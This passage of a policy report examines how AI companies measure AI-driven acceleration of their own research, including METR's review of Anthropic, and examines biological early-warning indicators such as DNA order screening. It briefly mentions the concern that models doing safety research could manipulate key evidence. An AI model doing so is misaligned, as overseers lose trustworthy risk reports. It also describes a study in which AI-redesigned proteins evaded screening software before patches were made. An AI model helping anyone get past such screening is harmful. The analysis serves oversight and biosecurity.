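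Some readers took the threshold to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve. In a note of 2 April, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress. The July version of the policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much training compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

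The July version also replaced the fixed baseline period of 2018 to 2024 with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold is reached if the company observes "or expects" a doubling of that pace and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. It is also reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

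This trigger is discretionary, since the company decides what it expects and what is plausible. Including expectations still makes sense, because if AI is speeding up its own improvement, waiting until the doubling is certain would use up much of the lead time.

### Why the speed-up is hard to see

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so surveys of researchers are an unreliable way to measure it. In a trial that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful", the main flaw being that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. When Anthropic reported a survey in which staff estimated that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive, Redwood Research's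 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

A controlled trial, in which programmers can use AI on some tasks and not on others, avoids this problem but has become harder to run. In an update on its newer trial, METR (2026) quotes a programmer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours, because they might have to spend 20 hours on them by hand. If programmers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, the trial will understate the gain, and the bias will grow as models improve.

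The amount of code an AI company ships is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how fast its research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, and the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's job, the other half goes no faster, and both matter equally to the result. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive, and less if the extra code is padded or trivial. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. Even allowing for the different baseline, few people would claim that research sped up nearly that much in a quarter.

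The pace of progress also rises by much less than researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gap. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If training compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms must improve at three times their usual rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

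Finding better algorithms takes computing for experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so doubling or tripling progress would require them to work 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required speedup to about ten times. She considers this very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is weak support because people judge their own speed badly.

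### Benchmarks

The remaining approach measures the models instead of the researchers. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into a single number, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. The speed-up is the index's current rate of increase divided by its earlier rate, so an index that used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19 has sped up by a factor of 1.9.

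The ratio depends on where the analyst divides the earlier period from the later one and on which models are included. It also assumes that a point gained near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one gained lower down. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much research, and they soon become too easy for strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

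A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This new training method would have steepened the slope whether or not AI had helped to invent it.

### A survey of sixteen people

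Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In May METR judged that the evidence did not support this conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey of 16. The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

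METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests of the model. It urged Anthropic to improve the survey and report more leading indicators. By then Anthropic had released a system card for a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in which it estimated that the speed-up was well below a doubling.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic published its next risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

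In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

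The public sentence was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off, when the company thought it might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already "crossed their early warning threshold".

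METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerns. If Anthropic was by then working at twice its earlier pace, it made progress that would once have taken about seven months before the public learned of the disagreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz. METR reviewed the report as part of a larger investigation.

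### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigators interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, including the date each became available to most staff. That date matters because a model starts to speed up research when employees get it, which may be months before its public release, if it is released at all.

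Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It takes no payment for such work and relies on donations (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), although AI companies give it free use of their models. This makes it more independent than the auditors whom Gujarat's factories paid, but Anthropic invited METR in and can decide not to do so again.

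METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence it could publish was the trend in AECI, which gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

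| Published in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | Well short of 2 |
| August | Anthropic, public report | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic, private report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| November | METR, overall judgement | About 2 |
| November | METR, AECI for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
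| November | METR, AECI for all developers' models | 1.4 |

The last row looks like the best argument against a doubling. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would not change the estimate for Anthropic.

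Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits when internal models are included.

### How much of it is AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

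In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that another factor may be Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reasoning training. The slope of the index for the best models from any company roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that increase came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models showed no similar increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's increase, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so they may not explain Anthropic's either.

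This is a serious objection, because the threshold requires automation to be a plausible cause of the doubling. METR's guess partly allows for it, and METR saw data that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders can't weigh the two accounts because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The next year should help to tell them apart, since a single change in training method would make the line steeper but leave it straight, whereas AI that speeds up its own improvement should bend it further upwards with each generation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

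### What the public may not check

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but not METR's broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

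Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good one. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing a company's best methods for speeding it up would make the danger worse. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any detail a sceptic needs, and Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, decides how far to apply it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too, so a second evaluator might have read it differently.

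The obvious remedy is for someone with legal powers to see the full version. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena it. A regulator that could read the evidence in confidence would protect Anthropic's methods equally well and would not need to be invited.

Anthropic's policy also warns that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, evaluators may have to treat key evidence as suspect, because the models could have manipulated it. METR already used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for analysing data.

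### Declaring the threshold met

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's central estimate was close to two, but its range extended well above and below that, so the evidence could not settle whether a doubling had already happened. Anthropic did not need to settle this because it relied partly on what it expected from future models. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, which may have made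 the filing franker than the August risk report.

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

- Pursue ambitious projects to protect its models from the most capable attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from insiders.
- Assess its models' behaviour systematically for signs of harmful goals.
- Become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so.
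- Publish risk reports on all this and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them.

None of these involves slowing down. Most come from the company's list of nonbinding safety goals, and Williams and Freund explain that reaching the threshold commits Anthropic only to pursue the relevant ones. The outside review is the firmest new duty, and METR had in effect just done one.

Once the threshold is crossed, the policy's remaining commitments to delay can apply, but they also depend on what competitors do. The policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would stop even a developer's chief executive from misusing its models, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. The policy is voluntary, and the company deals with California's law in separate documents, so the declaration had no legal effect under that law.

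### The six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. On 12 September, while METR was still at work, he had called on the whole industry to slow down.

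Anthropic could have chosen to delay without any threshold, and none of the planned measures required it to delay after crossing one. The declaration may still have helped, since it is harder to carry on as usual after telling investors that progress is about to double.

Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Of these two measures, only the wait directly affects how models help to build their successors, because that speed-up comes from using them inside the company.

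The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. An effect this small is plausible because researchers can keep improving algorithms while the large training run waits. The delay would still help security and alignment staff, who would get the full six weeks to work. But if the threshold is meant to gain lead time before dangerous models exist, this response gains almost none.

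### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI publishes a different kind of indicator, the share of research tasks that its agents complete unaided. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which is close to the junior researcher in Anthropic's old threshold. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

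Figures from real work are a useful check on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that OpenAI's and Google's models complete 80 percent of the time inside the companies with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark length was 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam concludes that forecasts of very rapid progress are mistaken. That conclusion is right about forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as if they were jobs, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, which covers only how fast scores on well-specified tasks are rising.

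OpenAI's measure can't show whether overall progress has doubled, because a company could automate half of its two-hour tasks and still be waiting for computing power or good ideas. The measure also depends on which tasks people hand over, so if researchers give the agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the change. Anthropic reports a similar measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate.

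OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 has thresholds for self-improvement too. A model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level has a leading indicator, which is an agent that surpasses human research scientists, and a lagging indicator, which is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That speedup is far larger than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes. The two companies use different thresholds and measurements, so nobody can tell from their announcements which of them is speeding up faster.

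## Choosing early signs of danger in AI-assisted biology

AI companies base their biological thresholds on what a model can do. Someone still has to turn the model's advice into a living pathogen, and regulators could watch the steps this takes. Engineers have analysed rare disasters step by step since 1975, when the US Reactor Safety Study broke a nuclear accident into smaller, observable events, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take that study as an inspiration but warn that its method assumes people can list most of the ways a system may fail. Nobody can make such a list for a general AI model, but it is more feasible for an engineered pathogen, because its makers need genetic material and laboratory work whatever AI they use.

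The table rates four indicators that regulators could use.

| Indicator | Lead time | Ease of observation | Who takes the reading | Room for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Days or weeks | Easy, since orders are digital | Suppliers, with government tests | Moderate |
| Ratings of biological design tools | Months or years | Easy for published tools, hard for private ones | Outside researchers, or the developers themselves | Low for outside ratings, high for self-ratings |
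| Steps towards mirror bacteria | Years, perhaps decades | Fairly easy while scientists publish | Scientists and their funders | High, since a project can have several purposes |
| Accidents and near misses | Little or none | Accidents fairly easy, near misses hard | The laboratory or company involved | High, since people can stay silent |

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA instead of making it. A customer sends a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. Many companies first use software to compare the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

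Screening DNA orders is a small trigger rule with two thresholds. If an order reaches a set length and resembles a listed sequence closely enough, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Staff then ship the order, refuse it or report it. Software applies the thresholds automatically, while staff use their discretion in deciding about the customer.

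A lower length threshold catches more dangerous sequences but also causes more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches with dangerous ones. The US government first published screening advice in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework released in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. The length threshold was to fall from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026, according to *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a notice from the supplier Eurofins Genomics to its customers.

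Before that date, the May 2025 executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The new policy keeps the 50-nucleotide threshold but takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the date set in the old framework.

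The main improvement is in who checks the screening. The old system relied mostly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Under the new system, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and verify the screening services. Scientists with federal life sciences grants may buy only from suppliers that use a verified service, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

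NIST will also send its own test cases to screening services and suppliers, similar to the surprise re-checks in Gujarat. These tests matter because a supplier loses a sale when it refuses an order. They will work only if suppliers can't recognise them. Volkswagen was able to cheat on laboratory emissions tests because its cars could detect when they were being tested. NIST may also lack the money for this work, since its duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

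The policy's biggest weakness is that it binds only recipients of federal research money. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and firms that do screen have to compete with it. This may be why major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would provide a basis for one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support as one source of the idea's momentum but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves.

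Other experts see smaller gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gronvall, who also criticised the July ban, points out that the new policy covers newly made benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use. The policy applies only in the United States. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts, but many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Hopkins thinks access to the American market may persuade foreign suppliers to screen anyway.

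A DNA order gives perhaps only a few days' warning before the customer receives the material, but that is enough because the supplier can withhold the DNA immediately.

### When AI redesigns the protein

Screening software checks whether DNA resembles known dangerous sequences because it can't directly measure whether the DNA could do harm, which is what regulators care about. In nature, resemblance is usually a good guide to harm, since proteins that do the same job tend to have a common ancestor and similar sequences. AI design software can weaken this link by proposing a protein that has a quite different sequence but may do the same job.

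In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to create altered versions of known dangerous proteins, on a computer only. They ran these variants through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use, and thousands went undetected. The team, which included people from the suppliers, then wrote and deployed patches for the tools. The researchers report on the Paraphrase Project page that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

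The result is both a warning and a fairly good example of how to repair an indicator. Researchers found the weakness by testing the tools themselves, not through anyone's misuse of it, and competing suppliers cooperated on the fix. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful, and failing to flag a variant that no longer works is not a missed alarm. However, the repair was slow. Wittmann and his Microsoft colleague Eric Horvitz wrote up the problem in October 2023, two years before the *Science* paper, and design software improved considerably in that time.

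The patches also work only for altered versions of proteins already on a list. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that the next challenge was to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous. No database can help with those, because there is nothing to compare them with.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another kind of signal, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This proof of concept puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A supplier that found the mark would know to look more closely, which could help separate ordinary designs from suspicious ones. The absence of a mark would mean little, since developers of other tools may not use it.

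Some of screening's strongest supporters now doubt that it is enough on its own. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They are working on those patches, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust than they had hoped. This admission goes against Alexanian's own interests, as Alexanian helped to build an open-source screening tool and is an author of the *Science* study.

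Sentinel Bio also wants to watch other places where someone might look for help, such as contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. One flagged order might be an innocent mistake. Flags from three different kinds of supplier about the same customer would be much stronger evidence, but only if someone can compare the reports. The new policy partly addresses this by having verified services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. These reports could also give the government a running count of flagged orders, but a rise would be hard to interpret because it might reflect a longer list, a lower threshold or a growing biotechnology industry.

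### Ratings of design tools

Design tools are used before orders are placed. These AI models, trained on biological data, propose new proteins or predict what a mutation will do. Evo 2 is one of the best known. Most fall below the compute thresholds in AI laws, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether computation is a good proxy for danger in this field. The alternative is for experts to examine and rate each tool.

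RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced AI biology tools in their Global Risk Index. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning worth a closer look. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity. Scientists who track epidemics or update vaccines want the same predictions, so a Red rating can't simply lead to a ban.

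About half of the tools therefore needed some follow-up. That isn't surprising for a sample of advanced tools, but it means the rating is better for deciding which tools to examine than for triggering heavy restrictions.

An index of AI biological tools goes out of date soon after it is published. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that will track new tools continuously. Software will eventually search the web for them, a language model will screen them first, and experts will review those that look most worrying. The public will get summaries, and trusted governments will get more detail and early warnings. Developers will also be able to get a risk score by entering a tool's features into a calculator. RAND describes the score as guidance, not a safety certificate, which is wise because a developer who wanted a low score could enter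 favourable answers.

Another RAND scoring method, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a risk scoring tool for artificial intelligence enabled biological design* (2026), gives separate ratings for the skill a person would need and for how severe the result could be across five functions of a virus, including which hosts it infects and how it spreads. Separate ratings are useful because the two can change for different reasons. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, reports that general AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. A student may therefore be able to use a design tool this year that only a specialist could use last year, even if its developer hasn't changed it. Raters would have to reassess old tools whenever general models improved.

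The tools themselves show little sign of a sudden jump. NTI's horizon scan for spring 2026 found "steady, incremental progress". That is somewhat reassuring, but a scan of published tools can't cover those that companies or governments keep private.

There is less agreement on what should follow from a high rating. NTI has proposed managed access, under which developers give riskier tools only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. RAND's August 2026 report on AI-enabled attacks recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Access controls do little once people have downloaded a tool, so it needs to be rated before release, when usually only the developer can test it.

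In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) find that abilities once confined to state weapons programmes are increasingly available to others. They attribute this to AI that adds to people's biological knowledge, AI that designs biological systems, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation. The report treats general AI models, biological data, biological tools and DNA synthesis as separate prevention problems, which supports watching more than one indicator.

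Its title refers to a strategy of deterring attacks by making the country better at detecting, withstanding and recovering from them. RAND's report also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Much of this protection would work without any warning, as the positive neutral buffer does for banks. It would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would not all be wasted if an alarm about AI proved false.

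### Steps towards mirror bacteria

Regulators could watch for the steps that lead to hazards that don't exist yet. Mirror bacteria are the clearest example. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Natural DNA, for instance, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

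In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in *Science* that nobody should create it. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might go unnoticed and multiply freely in people, animals and plants. Many antibiotics might not work on mirror bacteria, and the predators that normally limit bacteria might be unable to eat them, so they could spread through the environment and change it irreversibly. The group thought countermeasures were feasible but probably not enough to prevent widespread harm. IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* summarises the argument.

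The warning about mirror bacteria came unusually early. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group behind it knew of no one still trying to make them, and BBC Science Focus gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years to overcome the technical obstacles. A 2024 essay, *Biological risk from the mirror world*, also put mirror bacteria decades away, but explicitly excluded any speedup from AI. If AI tripled the pace of research, 10 to 30 years of work would take roughly 3 to 10.

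Almost everyone in the debate accepts that creating a mirror organism should be off limits. But a rule triggered by its creation would take effect only once the hazard existed, so the trigger has to be an earlier step, and scientists disagree about which. The 2024 group wanted research to continue on synthetic cells and on mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It asked only that people "consider" governing the technologies that lead to mirror life.

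The mirror ribosome illustrates why the choice is difficult. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror-image drugs more cheaply. It would also be an essential part of a mirror bacterium. Banning work at that step would leave years more to respond but would stop useful chemistry, perhaps to prevent a hazard that nobody would ever have created. A ban at a later step would allow that chemistry but leave less time to respond to anyone who violated the ban.

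During 2025 the discussion moved from whether there was a danger to what to do about it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the group set up to organise talks, worked towards a global agreement not to create mirror life (AMR.Solutions, *The threat of mirror bacteria*, 2025). In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by stronger government action. By the end of the year the fund was warning that other kinds of bioscience might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. A rule aimed only at people who intend to make mirror bacteria would miss this route, so the question of earlier steps became more urgent.

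In February 2026, WHO published questions and answers that supported research on mirror molecules but called for clear red lines around organisms that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). In March, the UN Secretary-General's science advisers asked for a global forum to decide where those lines should be. The US National Academies held a workshop on governing the milestones that come before mirror bacteria. The July 2026 American ban lists the creation of mirror organisms among its outcomes but not the earlier steps. Several private funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they won't fund work to create them. In July, RAND researchers still described mirror life as hypothetical in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). There is still broad disagreement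 about limits on research that stops short of a living organism.

A good threshold would be a step that every route to mirror bacteria must include, because banning only one route would leave the others open. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters to map the possible routes and their bottlenecks, partly to help with monitoring. Monitoring is fairly easy for now because the field is small and its scientists want to publish. It would be much harder if a laboratory wanted to hide its work or described the same step as drug research.

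### Accidents and near misses

Accidents are easier to interpret than any of these indicators. If a worker falls ill with a strain from her own laboratory, that is evidence that containment failed. Officials also respond to laboratory accidents, as they did to the anthrax and smallpox mistakes of 2014. But if a pathogen spreads easily, the accident may already have started an epidemic. Even then the cause can be unclear, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows.

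Attacks are also too rare to show whether the risk is changing. The report of a 2026 workshop at the Center for Global Security Research, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that soldiers and terrorists have almost never used biological agents and that there is "no good explanation" for this. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2 percent a year. The chance of five years without one would be 0.98⁵ ≈ 90 percent. If AI doubled the annual risk to 4 percent, that chance would still be 0.96⁵ ≈ 82 percent, so regulators could learn almost nothing from five such years about whether the risk had doubled.

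Near misses are more common and come earlier. They include an infection caught before it spreads, a refused DNA order or a user whom an AI company bans for asking dangerous questions. But the people who know about them often have reasons to stay quiet. For example, the penalties in the July 2026 policy may discourage a researcher who notices a danger late from reporting it. In American aviation, pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes in confidence, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty. Biology could copy this, but regulators would have to expect more reports at first and not mistake the increase for growing danger.

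### How low to set the threshold

Any of these indicators is useful only if the threshold leaves enough time for the response, and AI makes that harder to judge. Suppose an ability doubles every 4 months, and measuring it and responding takes 12 months. The ability doubles three times in those 12 months, so it grows 2³ = 8 times. For the response to be ready in time, the threshold must sit at one eighth of the dangerous level. In general:

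threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−L/d)

L is the time needed to measure and respond, and d is the doubling time. If the ability doubles every 2 months instead, there are six doublings, and the threshold must be 1/2⁶, or 1/64, of the dangerous level. Halving the doubling time squares the fraction, from 1/8 to 1/64.

| Time to measure and respond | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
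|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

Twelve months is not a pessimistic figure. Officials took 18 months to write the November screening policy, which allows another 340 days for its requirements to take effect. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices took about six months just to report its results. The 24-month row is the Transformer writer's guess at how long a law would take if legislators started on it only after a model had crossed the threshold.

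Regulators who acted on a very low threshold would have many false alarms. At one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, a model may be hardly more useful than a textbook, and a test may not detect the difference. Even the Active Site trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but AI may speed up its own improvement. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, three doublings take 4 + 3 + 2.25 = 9.25 months. With a threshold at one eighth, the response would then come nearly three months late. Progress can also come in jumps, as it may have done with reasoning models. A person who needs five skills to carry out a project, and gets help with four, may gain almost nothing until a new model supplies the fifth. If growth slows, the threshold triggers the response much too early.

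The calculation needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the number of people who could complete a task. A test score out of 100, by contrast, can't double once it passes 50. The time between tests also adds to L. If evaluators test every six months, a model may cross the threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed for almost six months. At a 4-month doubling time, adding six months to L lowers the threshold from one eighth to about one twenty-third.

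Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. In the formula, this means using the fastest plausible doubling time. If the doubling time is between 2 and 4 months, the cautious choice is 2 months, which gives a threshold of one sixty-fourth, even if that is hard to measure.

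The other way to cope is to shorten the response. With a 2-month doubling time, cutting the response from 12 months to 4 raises the threshold from 1/64 to 1/4 of the dangerous level, where a test has a much better chance of detecting something real. Regulators could do this by responding in two stages. At 1/64, they would begin eight months of inexpensive preparation, such as drafting the rules, lining up independent testers and checking that DNA suppliers' software can handle the changes. At 1/4, they would start the restrictions, which would have four months to take effect.
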